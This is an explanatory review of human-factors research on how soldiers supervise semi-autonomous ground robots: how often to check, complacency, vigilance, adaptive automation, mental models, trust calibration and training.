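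Barber and colleagues take the drop in requests as early evidence that a robot should adjust its reports to how busy the soldier is rather than follow a fixed schedule. That makes sense for routine news. However, the drop shows only what busy soldiers did, and the robot's surroundings are no safer when its supervisor is busy. A robot that stopped reporting at those times could withhold an important report.

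### Why 12 seconds may be too often

The soldiers had an unusually strong reason to ask for reports. The simulation paused repeatedly to question them about the safety of their own surroundings and the robot's. The robot's route counted as unsafe if three consecutive reports were unsafe, so a soldier who skipped every second report could never find three in a row. To be sure of the answer, they needed practically every report, which meant asking every 10 seconds. They asked every 12.4 seconds on average, which is close to that.

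Soldiers also differed widely in how often they checked, so the average does not mean that a typical soldier checked steadily every 12 seconds. A route took about 140 seconds, so only about 14 new reports were available. At the middle setting, soldiers made an average of 12.9 requests with a standard deviation of 9.5, which is possible only if some asked much more often than new reports arrived. Some may have opened the same report as text and as a picture, and others must have asked very rarely.

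The soldiers had also heard that their requests would teach the robot how often to report, which may have encouraged them to ask. They could find out about people near the robot, but in this part of the experiment they could not steer, stop or rescue it, and it never got stuck. Their requests were therefore more like reading a scout's messages than checking whether a machine was still working.

Above all, a report took only one click and a glance at another part of the same screen. The soldiers did not have to take a hand off a weapon or look away from a real street, and those who asked for reports more often did not find fewer threats. In the illustrative rule, the best interval between checks grows with the square root of the time a check takes. If a check took 15 seconds instead of 1, the best interval would grow from 12.4 seconds to about 48. Soldiers in the field might not follow this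 rule, but the calculation shows how strongly the result could depend on reports being so easy to request.

In Barber and colleagues' study, soldiers who asked for more reports were better at judging whether their own route had been safe. The researchers had expected soldiers who read many reports to lose track of their own surroundings. The correlation was 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect relationship, and it was the only statistically significant one of the fifteen they calculated. They call the finding puzzling and suggest that some soldiers put more effort into everything. That seems likelier than the possibility that news about the robot's street helped soldiers understand their own. The correlation concerns only the soldier's route, so it doesn't show that frequent checks improved anyone's understanding of the robot's situation.

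### Text, pictures and the cost of a look

The soldiers could choose a text report, which gave the numbers of threats, especially dangerous threats and harmless people, or a picture. The picture showed the view from the robot's camera with boxes around the threats, which the soldiers had to count themselves. Seventeen soldiers mostly chose text reports and twelve mostly chose pictures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most quickly settled on a favorite and kept to it however busy they were, although 25 of the 29 used both at least once.

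Some soldiers said that text was faster for this reason. Others had trouble telling the numbers apart, because every category appeared in the same type. Text suited the safety rules, which depended entirely on counting. But a supervisor who wants to know why a robot has stopped may learn more from a picture of the branch in front of it than from any count.

In the other half of the experiment, the robot sent the soldiers 32 requests in about ten minutes, one every 15 to 20 seconds. Each request included a view from the robot and a view from above. The soldiers had to choose a route around obstacles or pick the building that the robot should watch. The researchers tried two displays for each kind of request.

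For routes, the soldiers chose correctly 72 percent of the time with long arrows that showed the whole path and where the robot would end up, and 55 percent of the time with short, bold arrows that showed only the direction. They rated the long arrows as somewhat more work. For buildings, they answered correctly 57 percent of the time with simple boxes around the candidates, and 45 percent of the time with a version that also grayed out the rest of the robot's view and added detail to the aerial view. Yet they rated the second version as easier to use, so people's ratings are evidently a poor way to find the display that helps them decide.

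The soldiers took between 3.8 and 5.1 seconds per answer on average, with no significant differences between the displays. Answers would probably take longer in the field, because the simulation stopped whenever a request appeared and the soldiers had nothing else to look at. Even so, four of them complained about having to turn away from their main task. Given the many wrong answers, five seconds may be too short for a good decision about the robot. Wrong answers also affect the interval between checks, because a supervisor who has to come back to correct a mistake has not saved any time.

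### What people do with the attention they get back

*Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) reports four experiments on how people divide their attention between robots and other work. In one, 16 people guided a simulated robot through a maze while solving addition and subtraction problems at the side of the same screen. They either teleoperated the robot or laid down a series of points for it to follow. The robot sometimes got stuck and needed help, and it stopped whenever it reached a goal.

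When the robot followed points by itself and gave no alert when it stopped, people took significantly longer to notice and deal with the stop than when they were teleoperating. A sound and a flashing icon removed the difference. More autonomy had let people become absorbed in the arithmetic, as it is meant to, but they were slower to help the robot when it needed them. A supervisor who notices late may have been complacent or may have used the time sensibly, depending on how valuable the other work was.

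The average delays were under three seconds, but the whole maze was always in view beside the arithmetic. A supervisor who looks at a robot every 11 minutes will, on average, find a silent failure five or six minutes after it happens. The alert also worked because the software could detect that the robot had stopped. It would not have caught a robot driving toward the wrong building.

In another experiment, eleven people managed three simulated robots that had to catch three opponents. At random moments, a game of Tetris interrupted them for varying periods, during which they could neither see nor command the robots. The researchers counted how often at least one robot was close enough to an opponent to detect it, both while people were attending to the robots and while they were playing Tetris.

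The results depended on what the robots did after carrying out their last command. In one version, people could send the whole team to a place, where the robots stopped and waited. The few people who used this command did well while attending to the robots but badly while away. In a second version, the robots reached the place and then searched for opponents or followed them. These robots made many more contacts during the interruptions than robots that behaved the same way but couldn't take team commands. They made fewer contacts while people were attending to them, apparently because people used that time to plan.

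The experiment had eleven participants and changed several features at once, so it can't isolate the cause. But it suggests that a person can lengthen a robot's neglect tolerance by spending more time on each instruction and by giving the robot something useful to do when the instruction runs out. A unit that measures neglect tolerance with hasty instructions may conclude that its robots need more frequent checks than they do.

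People also adapt when robots need attention too often. Goodrich and colleagues had 23 people steer three simulated robots to goals that kept appearing around a map. In the most complex surroundings, teleoperated robots could not go without attention long enough for one person to serve each in turn. The researchers' model assumed that people would still serve the robots in turn, and it predicted worse results than the participants achieved. The participants instead spread the robots out, steered whichever one was near a goal and ignored goals that were far from any robot.

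A fourth experiment compared how much work different displays create. Thirty people chose routes so that three robots would reach their targets at coordinated times with as little risk as possible. A map on which they could adjust individual paths took more clicks and felt harder to use than displays of arrival times or risk, and it led to riskier choices. It saved time only when parts of the map were off limits. A supervisor who needs to know only whether a ground robot will arrive on time may be able to check it faster with a single number than with a map, and at least as well.

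## What do people miss when they stop watching?

People who stop watching a robot miss changes in its situation, so when they have to take over, they need longer to understand what has happened. If the robot has been reliable and they are busy with other work, they can also overlook a fault that is in plain view. People who watch without a break miss things too, because attention declines during long, uneventful watches and even alert people miss changes on a crowded display.

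Most of this evidence comes from simulated cockpits and control tasks. The studies of ground robots described below used a simulation and recorded video.

### Taking over without knowing what happened

A soldier who drives a robot by hand learns about its surroundings while driving. If the robot slips, the soldier learns that the ground is soft, and if it fails to fit through a gap, the soldier learns that the gap is too narrow. When software drives, the supervisor learns these things only by deliberately checking. If the robot then stops and needs help, a supervisor who hasn't been watching has to work out its situation from scratch.

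In a 1995 experiment, an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, took over some or all of the decisions in a navigation task. After the system failed, people took longer to decide what to do, and slower decisions were associated with poorer situation awareness. People lost less awareness when they kept more control. They probably lost awareness because they had shifted from working through the information themselves to passively receiving the results.

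In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), thirty people shared a simulated control task with a computer in various ways. They performed best in normal conditions when the computer carried out the actions, but they recovered worse from automation failures if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. For a ground robot, carrying out the actions mostly means driving. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that letting the robot drive itself, which frees a soldier's hands and eyes, could also make it harder for the soldier to take over.

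Automated cars are closer to ground robots. In one experiment, drivers responded much later to every kind of critical event when the car drove itself than when they drove, even though an alarm warned them of an imminent collision. They may have lost track of the traffic, or they may have known about the alarm and waited for it. The delay alone doesn't show which, but a better understanding of the traffic would help only if they had lost track of it.

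People can sometimes take back control without difficulty. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 young adults three simulated flight tasks: keeping a target centered with a joystick, watching gauges and managing fuel. For 18 of them, software took over one task for ten minutes and then gave it back, four times in all. They did not perform significantly worse afterwards than before. But the handovers followed a fixed sequence and nothing had gone wrong, so nobody had to work out what the software had done. When people struggle after a failure, it is probably more because they are surprised and missing information than because they have lost skill, at least over periods this short.

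While the software was in charge, the researchers introduced small errors and asked people to note them and report them at the end. People reported 50 percent of the errors in keeping the target centered, 40 percent of the gauge errors and 25 percent of the fuel errors. Some may have noticed errors and forgotten them, but the figures are low for people who knew there were errors to find.

### Overlooking faults in automation that usually works

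The same report describes a second experiment, in which 24 adults performed the three tasks in four half-hour sessions. They controlled the joystick and the fuel by hand while software watched four gauges and corrected malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes, and the software missed some. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key. Anyone who looked at the right gauge could see these silent failures.

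For some participants, the software's reliability stayed constant, with half of this group getting software that caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions and the other half getting software that caught 9. For the rest, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. After 40 minutes, the group with changing reliability was catching more than 80 percent of the failures, while the group with constant reliability still caught far fewer.

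For the last 20 minutes, the researchers turned the software off, so it caught no malfunctions, and left the rest of the task unchanged. The group with constant software began to notice more malfunctions but never caught up with the other group. Although they had seen the software fail before, their earlier habits still affected how well they watched.

In a 1993 journal article on this research, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported that the large gap began at about 20 minutes. They also found that people who only had to watch the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. Detection suffered when people had other work to do and the software's reliability was steady, and a supervisor who checks only occasionally is in that position. The researchers called the effect complacency, a term aviation safety investigators use for unjustifiably assuming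 that all is well and failing to keep watch.

Experience doesn't seem to protect people from complacency. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, it affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. An operator who has sent a robot down the same supply route a hundred times may judge the route better than a newcomer and still overlook a run that goes wrong.

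The experiment used much less reliable software than most units would accept in a robot they meant to leave alone. The researchers thought complacency could also matter at 99 percent reliability, but they didn't test this. At 96 malfunctions an hour, software that reliable would miss about one per hour, so experimenters would need many hours to learn how often people caught the misses. A robot's reliability also varies with the terrain, which might keep supervisors more alert, but they would have to see some of the failures to know that it varied.

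### Can a missed fault be the result of good judgment?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who have studied how people supervise machines, object that a missed fault does not prove complacency. Someone with several tasks should check a reliable machine only rarely, because most checks would find nothing and take time from work that needs it. They will miss some faults even if they check as often as they should. To call them complacent, a researcher has to show that they checked less often than that.

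In the gauge experiment, each failure stayed visible for ten seconds, so someone who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds would catch only about a third of the failures, however alert they were. To catch them all, they would have to glance at least every ten seconds while steering with a joystick and managing fuel. The researchers had asked participants to supervise the software but told them to focus on steering and fuel, so someone who didn't check the gauges for half a minute could reasonably claim to have followed instructions.

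But good judgment doesn't easily explain all the results. In the group with constant software, some people had seven failures to catch every ten minutes and others had two. Those with seven had much more reason to look often, which should have helped them catch a larger share, but their detection rates did not differ significantly from the others'. The group whose software kept changing had the same average number of failures as the constant group, four and a half every ten minutes, yet caught far more of them. Those who share Moray and Inagaki's view could reply that a changeable machine should be checked more often because what people know about it soon goes out of date.

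*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives attention a central role in these errors. If that is right, someone could look straight at a gauge and still not notice that the pointer had moved, so looking more often would not necessarily help.

To tell whether someone who missed a fault was complacent, researchers would need to record eye movements and work out in advance how often the person should look. That requires telling participants how serious a missed fault is compared with a mistake in their other work, and estimating how often faults occur and how long a look takes. Someone who looked less often than they should have was complacent, but someone who looked often enough could still miss a fault that came and went between looks. If their eyes were on the gauge during the fault, they failed to notice what it showed, and a different schedule would not have helped.

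The distinction also matters after an accident. Suppose a robot sits in a ditch for nine minutes before anyone notices. A supervisor following the illustrative rule for check intervals might look every 11 minutes, so this could happen even if they did everything right. An investigator who only knows that nobody looked for nine minutes can't tell whether the supervisor was careless, the unit chose a bad interval, or the delay was a reasonable tradeoff for getting other work done.

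### People who keep watching miss things too

Occasional checking should be compared with continuous monitoring as people actually do it, and people are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps. Now and then the pointer made a double step, which they had to report. They missed about 15 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and about 25 percent in the second, and then got only slightly worse.

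Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. They have since found it in people who monitor computer networks for intrusions, partly automated trains and industrial processes. None of these people were supervising ground robots, but continuously monitoring a robot that rarely fails is a similar job, because little happens for long stretches and the watcher has little to do. Better autonomy makes the job more monotonous. A supervisor who looks for a few seconds at a time probably avoids this decline, although other work can also be tiring.

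People can miss a great deal even after watching for only a short time. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009), 16 young adults ran five-minute reconnaissance missions with a simulated ground robot and a simulated aircraft. The ground robot drove itself along a planned route and stopped seven times per mission, when it reached a place of interest or something blocked its path. A bar on the screen then flashed until the participant looked at the robot's camera view and told it to continue or take another route. Meanwhile, participants identified targets for the aircraft and answered radio messages.

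Participants also had a map showing targets they had already identified. Eight times per mission, one of these targets moved two squares, and participants were supposed to press the space bar if they noticed. They caught 35.2 percent of the moves that happened while they were working with the aircraft, but only 13.3 percent when the ground robot had stopped and its bar was flashing. They were at the screen the whole time, but a flash in one place can keep people from noticing a movement in another, an effect called change blindness.

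A supervisor who looks away from a display faces a similar difficulty. If a target moves in the meantime, the supervisor has to notice that it isn't where they remember it. A quick check may therefore show where everything is but not what has changed, unless the display marks the changes.

People's gaze can also be a poor guide to what needs attention. To test the eye-tracking tool Attune, Zhou and colleagues showed 12 people with no special experience eight minutes of side-by-side video from two household robots. The robots did chores in a kitchen or living room, or searched a hallway for a missing person. The researchers counted how often people's eyes moved from one robot to the other and noted what the second robot was doing at the time. An activity that filled 10 percent of the video but attracted 20 percent of these shifts would score 2.

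Precise movements of the robot's arm and gripper attracted more shifts than their share of the video would predict (a score above 1), while driving and standing idle attracted fewer (below 1). People agreed fairly well on which actions drew their attention when they saw the same setting, but much less when they saw different ones. One participant reported getting bored when a robot became stuck and paying attention again when it seemed to have found a new object.

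For a fleet supervisor, a robot that has stopped moving may be the one in trouble. However, the experiment didn't measure whether people missed faults. The participants could not control the robots, and they had been told to talk aloud to them, which may have changed where they looked. Attune provides the record of eye movements needed in the dispute over complacency, but Zhou and colleagues didn't specify where people should have looked, so there is no standard for judging that record.

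### Better routine work, worse recovery

A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on different degrees of automation. As automation increased, routine performance clearly improved, and workload tended to fall, though less consistently. But when the automation failed, people performed worse with the more automated versions, and their situation awareness was also poorer.

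The losses seemed most likely once automation went from helping people analyze information to choosing what to do. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes a simulated battle that shows why this might happen. Participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to attack it. One version of the software gave them facts about each possible pairing, such as distances, and left the choice to them. Other versions ranked all the options, showed the best three or recommended one.

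Correct recommendations made people faster and more accurate. When the software was wrong, people given recommendations made much worse choices, but people given only facts did not. The damage was greater when the software was right 80 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent. People rely more on software that is rarely wrong, so they are less prepared for its mistakes.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo therefore recommend heavily automating the gathering and analysis of information, but leaving people a substantial part in risky decisions. For a ground robot, that could mean showing the supervisor how steep two routes are and letting the supervisor pick one. This works if the supervisor is there to choose. A robot that someone checks every ten minutes has to make most of its own decisions, so a unit that wants to check only occasionally has to automate at least some decisions,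 even though this is the more troublesome kind of automation.

The meta-analysis can't be used to predict how much worse a recovery would be. Onnasch and colleagues summarized effects by their statistical significance, which indicates whether a difference was reliable but not how large it was in seconds or errors. The experiments also covered different kinds of work, so a pattern across them may not hold for any particular robot. Researchers who examined several commercial aviation accidents have since called for experiments on automation to use more realistic failures. A real robot can fail slowly, for example by drifting a little farther off its route every minute, and people may cope with that differently than with a sudden shutdown.

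### Giving help when someone starts to miss things

One proposed remedy is adaptive automation, which changes how much the software does during a mission. The software might take over a task when an attack begins, or when measurements of the operator suggest overload. In principle, people stay involved because they do the work themselves until they need help.

In the main experiment of their Army-funded study, Parasuraman and colleagues tested this on another 16 young adults, using the same simulated ground robot and aircraft. The help was software that identified the aircraft's targets. In one version, everyone received it halfway through each five-minute mission. In the adaptive version, they received it then only if they had noticed fewer than half of the first four changes on the map. In another, they received no help. The percentages below cover the second half of each mission.

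| | No help | Help for everyone | Help only if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Fixed and adaptive help both improved all three results. Adaptive help did significantly better on map changes and workload, but not on the questions. With help, participants also answered more radio calls, but they didn't deal with the ground robot's stops significantly faster, even though they had less to do elsewhere.

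Adaptive help beat fixed help, but it is hard to see why. In 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, participants missed enough changes to receive the software, and they got the same help at the same moment as in the fixed version. Leaving out the people who hadn't needed it did not change the results. The software therefore treated nearly everyone alike, though Parasuraman and colleagues credit its sensitivity to individual differences. The experiment is good evidence that relieving people of one task helps them notice changes elsewhere, but much weaker evidence for waiting until they start missing things.

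The experiment also didn't measure what happens when the target software fails. The software's help frees attention, but it also gives the supervisor another automated process to oversee, and the supervisor may come to rely too heavily on that one as well. Critics of adaptive automation add that a system is harder to predict when it changes its own role. A soldier who looks back at a display after several minutes would have to find out both where the robot is and which tasks the software has taken over.

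Another difficulty with using this method in the field is that nobody has a complete list of what a supervisor should notice on a real mission. The software could count the changes people missed because the experimenters had planned every one. A unit could plant false changes on the map to test its supervisors, but that would add to their work and might mislead them about the enemy. It could track their eyes instead, although someone can look at a change without noticing it.

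## What must team members know about the robot's abilities, and how do they learn it?

A supervisor who checks a robot only occasionally has to know more about it than someone who watches it continuously, because the supervisor must predict what happens between checks and can't just react to what the robot does.

If a robot normally moves at 1.5 meters per second, it should travel 180 meters in two minutes. If the display shows that it has moved only 60 meters, it may have stood still for 80 seconds, driven at a third of its usual speed or stopped sending its position. Each explanation calls for a different response. A supervisor who knows that the robot moves slowly through long grass, and remembers that this stretch has long grass, can go back to other work.

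This knowledge is a mental model, a person's working idea of what the robot can do, how it decides and how it fails. In *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams*, Ososky, Schuster and colleagues (2013) say people run mental models in their heads to predict what a system will do next. According to *Leveraging Features of Human-Technology Teams*, soldiers need accurate models of what their robots can do, cannot do and will likely do.

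### What to know before looking away

In trials, people ran into trouble because they did not know a robot's limits, how it freed itself, what to do when the radio link dropped or what new software had changed. The case for learning early signs of failure, recovery times and the meaning of confidence statements rests mostly on reasoning, not trial results. No trial taught any one of these things to some crews and withheld it from others, so the trials can't show how much knowing each one helps.

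A supervisor first has to know the terrain, tasks and conditions in which the robot stops working reliably. In 2020, the US Army spent five weeks at Fort Carson, Colorado, testing experimental robotic combat vehicles, which were old M113 troop carriers with new electronics. Breaking Defense's *Robots & Puddles* reports that the vehicles were fairly good at detecting rocks, stumps and logs and driving around them. But they could not judge the depth of a pothole or ditch, and their sensors could not distinguish a little puddle from one eight feet deep. When the robots couldn't make sense of something, an operator had to look through their sensors and tell them what to do.

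Those vehicles are too old to show what robots can do in 2026, but the puddles show that it helps a supervisor to know where a robot is likely to fail. A supervisor who knows that a robot can't judge standing water can find the wet places on the route and check when the robot reaches them. An overall success rate, such as 95 percent of trips, doesn't help the supervisor decide when to look.

The supervisor should also know how the robot usually fails and what tends to happen just before it does. Ososky and colleagues cite a 2005 review by Carlson and Murphy, which found that ground robots in the field ran for 6 to 20 hours between failures. The robots got stuck, lost power or communications, or had faulty sensors and controllers. If failures occurred at random at those rates, a two-hour mission had a 10 to 28 percent chance of at least one. A robot that is about to get stuck may back up several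 times in one place, or spin its wheels faster than it moves. A supervisor who recognizes these signs can check again after one minute instead of ten.

Silent failures need separate attention because the display may look normal. *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) describes an October 2018 exercise in which a crew of soldiers and a crew of Marines operated an armed robotic Humvee from a second vehicle. Their video sometimes froze, and once the icon for their own vehicle stopped moving on the map. The developers explained that an icon would stick only if the software had stopped working, the link had dropped or the system had lost track of its position. At a glance, a stuck icon looks like a parked vehicle, but a supervisor who knows about this failure can look for other signs that the display is still updating.

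Some robots can free themselves when they get stuck, which can confuse people who don't expect it. Engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory gave a robot a routine for doing this. At first the routine started automatically, and some users were confused and struggled with the robot for control, according to *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005). The engineers changed the software so that the robot asked for permission first.

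A stuck robot can ask permission to free itself when somebody is at the controls, but one that someone checks every ten minutes could wait nearly that long for an answer. It would often do better to try without asking, provided that the supervisor knows what the maneuver looks like and how long it takes. If the maneuver rarely works after the first two minutes, a supervisor who sees the robot rocking back and forth should leave it alone and check again two minutes later.

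### When the radio link drops

A robot that loses its link may stop, drive back to where the link last worked, or carry on to its destination. A robot that carries on at 1.5 meters per second can be 900 meters away after ten minutes. A supervisor who doesn't know which of these the robot will do can't tell where to look for it.

The Wingman crews lost their link to the vehicle during the exercise, and several of them said this damaged their trust in it. The display showed that communications had gone down but didn't tell them what to do. Participants asked to practice link loss in training and to see the radio's effective range, about one kilometer, on the map. The developers planned to add a message telling the crew to wait until the system reconnected. The robot's software already had settings for lost communications, but the program was not using them.

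The Wingman vehicles are also no longer in use, but a crew with a newer robot still needs to know how long the robot waits for a lost link to return and what it does if the link stays down. The crew also needs to know whether the robot will later carry out a stop command sent during the outage or never receive it.

In *Humans and Autonomy*, Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) quote a 2012 Pentagon directive that required designers to ensure that semi-autonomous weapons would not select and engage new targets by themselves if communications failed. The quoted passage did not forbid a weapon from attacking a target that an authorized operator had already selected, and it did not specify where the vehicle should go. Soldiers near an armed robot therefore could not assume from this rule that a lost link made the weapon safe.

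### What reports mean, and how updates change them

A correct report can mislead someone who doesn't know what it refers to. Bruemmer and colleagues describe a robot approaching a doorway. The door frame disappears from the camera's view before the robot reaches it, so the operator sees the next room and may assume the robot is already inside. When the robot detects the frame and won't move forward, the operator sees a warning that the way is blocked, while the camera shows an open room.

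Confidence statements leave more room for misunderstanding. Suppose a robot labels a shape in a doorway as a person with 80 percent confidence. This number is useful if about 80 of every 100 shapes labeled this way turn out to be people. But perhaps nobody has compared it with actual results, or it may be accurate in daylight but not at dusk. The supervisor needs to know how the developers tested the number and in what conditions. "Route clear" could mean that the robot can see the whole road and has found nothing on it, or only that it has detected no obstacle so far.

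A software update can change any of these facts. In the Wingman program, engineers updated the simulator several times in October 2018, the last time three days before training began. As a result, the gunner's station at first could not select targets in the simulator.

The Wingman gunners also complained that the weapon and its camera jumped when the gunners switched between safe and armed. The developers had designed the weapon to rise in a particular mode, but they hadn't expected crews to disarm it between targets. They turned this mode off on the vehicle before turning it off in the simulator, so for a while soldiers could learn a behavior in the simulator that the vehicle no longer had.

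The closest experiment on a change in reliability used a diagnostic aid rather than a robot. As Ososky and colleagues describe it, the aid was always right at first, and then its reliability dropped to 80 percent. People who experienced the drop rated the aid as less reliable than did people whose aid had been right 80 percent of the time throughout. Nobody told them what had changed or why. Soldiers might overreact in the same way if an update made their robot worse, and they might keep checking too often if it made the robot better. It would be sensible to tell them what the update changed and to send the robot over familiar ground before leaving it alone again, although the experiment tested neither remedy.

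### Where wrong mental models come from

People form a mental model of a robot before they have full information about it. In *From Tools To Teammates*, Phillips, Ososky and colleagues (2011) argue that people's models of intelligent robots are primitive, often incomplete or wrong, and easily influenced by superficial features. The 2013 review by Ososky and colleagues gives examples. In one study, people's ratings of a robot's reliability changed with its appearance. In another, people judged vehicles with arms to be more aggressive and intelligent than vehicles without them. People also assumed that a robot knew more about Chinese landmarks if it spoke Chinese.

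Those studies collected people's impressions and didn't show that anyone supervised a robot badly as a result. But a similar mistake could easily happen in the field. Engineers may have built a robot's ability to spot a gunman in a doorway separately from its ability to see that a ditch is too wide to cross, and one may work much better than the other. A person who can do one can also do the other, so team members may naturally expect the same of a robot.

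Bruemmer and colleagues studied understanding more directly in three experiments with an indoor robot that participants could not see from their station. In safe mode, people drove the robot while software prevented collisions. In shared mode, the robot drove itself and people could redirect it.

In the first experiment, 107 visitors to a science exposition had one minute to find five objects. Their ages ranged from 3 to 78, with an average of 14. Those who used shared mode found an average of 2.87 objects, compared with 2.35 for those who used safe mode. The robot evidently drove better than these beginners, but the result doesn't show whether they understood it.

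The second experiment tested a display that showed people the surroundings as the robot had mapped them. Sixty-four museum visitors, mostly high school students, drove for three minutes in safe mode and tried to map as much of a maze as possible. All had a flat map. Half also had live video, and the other half had a three-dimensional map that software built from the robot's laser scans. Both groups explored about the same amount, but people with the three-dimensional map tried to drive in a blocked direction 11.0 times on average, compared with 14.3 times for people with video. The three-dimensional map also needed about a fiftieth as much data as the video.

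Bruemmer and colleagues interpret these blocked commands as moments when people did not understand why the robot had stopped them. The map may have helped people understand the robot, or it may just have made the walls easier to see. Either benefit would be useful to a supervisor who has looked away.

In the third experiment, 20 teams of six searched for three mannequins, with separate pairs handling the camera, the driving and the navigation. Teams in shared mode took an average of 467 seconds and gave 16.8 blocked commands, compared with 641 seconds and 25.1 blocked commands in safe mode. The rates were similar, at 2.2 blocked commands per minute in shared mode and 2.3 in safe mode, so teams in shared mode gave fewer blocked commands mostly because they finished sooner. All the drivers had the three-dimensional map, so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from a shared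 understanding. The three experiments provide only indirect evidence about checking, because nobody had to leave the robot and come back to it.

### Trust that fits the situation

An accurate mental model helps people develop calibrated trust, which is reliance that matches how reliable the robot is in a given situation. A supply robot may be safe to leave alone for long periods on a dry road but need continuous monitoring at a flooded crossing. A supervisor who trusts it too much at the crossing may lose the robot, an error researchers call misuse. Trusting it too little on the road is called disuse, and leads the supervisor to monitor the robot unnecessarily or leave it behind.

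Ososky and colleagues argue against simply trying to increase trust. A robot can be useful without being perfectly reliable if people can predict where it will fail. They also point out that the decision to use a robot depends on the alternative. A soldier might sensibly send a clumsy robot to deal with a bomb, since the other choice is to do it by hand.

It is harder to tell whether particular soldiers have calibrated trust. In interviews conducted for an Army research program and published in 2017, 12 junior enlisted soldiers and 6 sergeants discussed how they would use an autonomous robot in an infantry squad, including during events such as a mortar attack and sniper fire. Eleven of the 12 junior soldiers liked the idea. They most often expressed complete trust in the robot to check routes, look for roadside bombs and determine its own location.

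The sergeants were more skeptical. They did not expect the robot to lighten the squad's load or provide useful route information unless the squad assigned it a dedicated operator. They commonly said they did not trust a robot that moved and thought entirely on its own. Both groups opposed letting the robot fire without a human involved.

Four of the six sergeants had worked with robots on deployment, so experience may explain some of their doubts. But the groups were small and individual answers varied widely. The robot was also hypothetical, so there was no record of its successes and failures to show which group's trust was better calibrated. The difference still matters for training. Sergeants decide how a squad uses its equipment and teach younger soldiers what it can do, so sergeants who doubt a good robot could keep it in the rear. If soldiers completely trust a robot's search for bombs,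 someone could be killed if it misses one.

### Learning the controls is not enough

At Fort Carson, soldiers told Brigadier General Richard Ross Coffman that they needed about 30 minutes to learn to operate the robots, when he had expected it to take days. Half an hour may well be enough to learn the buttons and the map, particularly for soldiers who grew up with video games, as Coffman suggested, but it isn't enough to learn how the robot behaves on every kind of ground. The soldiers had two weeks of training and a week of live fire, followed by two weeks of maneuvers, and many of the robots' quirks emerged in the field.

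*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 12 soldiers. Eight operated the robotic vehicles or their guns, and four worked in the crewed vehicles that carried these operators. Despite substantial training, the soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to use the new technology.

| How far soldiers agreed that the vehicle was | Operators | Gunners |
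|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Safe | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Trustworthy | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Autonomous | 1.43 | 2.00 |

On a separate scale from 0 to 100, operators rated their trust in the vehicles' cameras and other awareness systems at about 26 on average, while the other crew members' averages ranged from about 43 to 52. Answers varied so much within these small groups that the exact differences mean little. Despite this low trust, three of the four gunnery crews earned a qualifying score in at least six of seven engagements, and only the least experienced crew did badly.

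The soldiers may have been right to drive by hand, so these results are not necessarily a case of disuse. The vehicles had technical problems, and safety limits reduced their speed in autonomous mode. The soldiers also said they weren't sure how reliable the systems were. Brewer and colleagues did not compare the ratings with each vehicle's measured reliability, so they could not determine whether the soldiers trusted the vehicles too little. If autonomous mode was too slow for the job, more training would not have solved the problem.

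Practice helped the Wingman crews. In rehearsals without ammunition, the soldiers' score rose from 519 out of 700 on the first day to 677 on the last, and the Marines' rose from 477 to 579. But in live fire on the last day, with the robot stationary, the soldiers scored 563 and the Marines 327, and there were several technical faults. The scores measure the whole crew's gunnery, so they are little help in judging how well people understood the robot's driving.

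The crews had also practiced the same kinds of engagements repeatedly. Two of the eight participants asked for more flexible training, warning that "overtraining a single scenario can overbuild confidence." A team that always sends its robot down the same dry track could likewise learn that the robot is reliable there and assume the same about wet ground.

The simulator could also mislead trainees because it turned the gun toward a target automatically, a feature that was not active on the real vehicle. Both crews liked the feature and wanted to use it outside. Trainers who use a simulator should therefore tell the crew how it differs from the real robot, and let them practice with the robot itself.

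### Letting people see the robot fail

A trainee may never see the robot fail during ordinary practice. If a robot fails at random once every 20 hours on average, a trainee who works with it for 8 hours has about a 67 percent chance of seeing no failure. If it fails once every 200 hours, the chance is still 82 percent after 40 hours of practice. Trainers therefore have to rely more on staged failures when the robot is more reliable.

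*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, compared telling people about automation failures with letting them experience some. In the experiment, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults that the system missed, while others only heard that failures might occur. Those who experienced the misses later became less complacent about the alarms and made fewer omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the automation has given no warning.

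Experiencing missed alarms did not make people more careful about the system's diagnoses or reduce commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice. The participants apparently learned about the kind of failure they had seen without becoming more cautious in general. For a ground robot, this suggests that trainers should stage both a silent failure, such as an obstacle the robot misses, and a wrong report, such as a claim that a flooded track is clear. This is an inference from a small experiment that involved a different kind of work and no robots.

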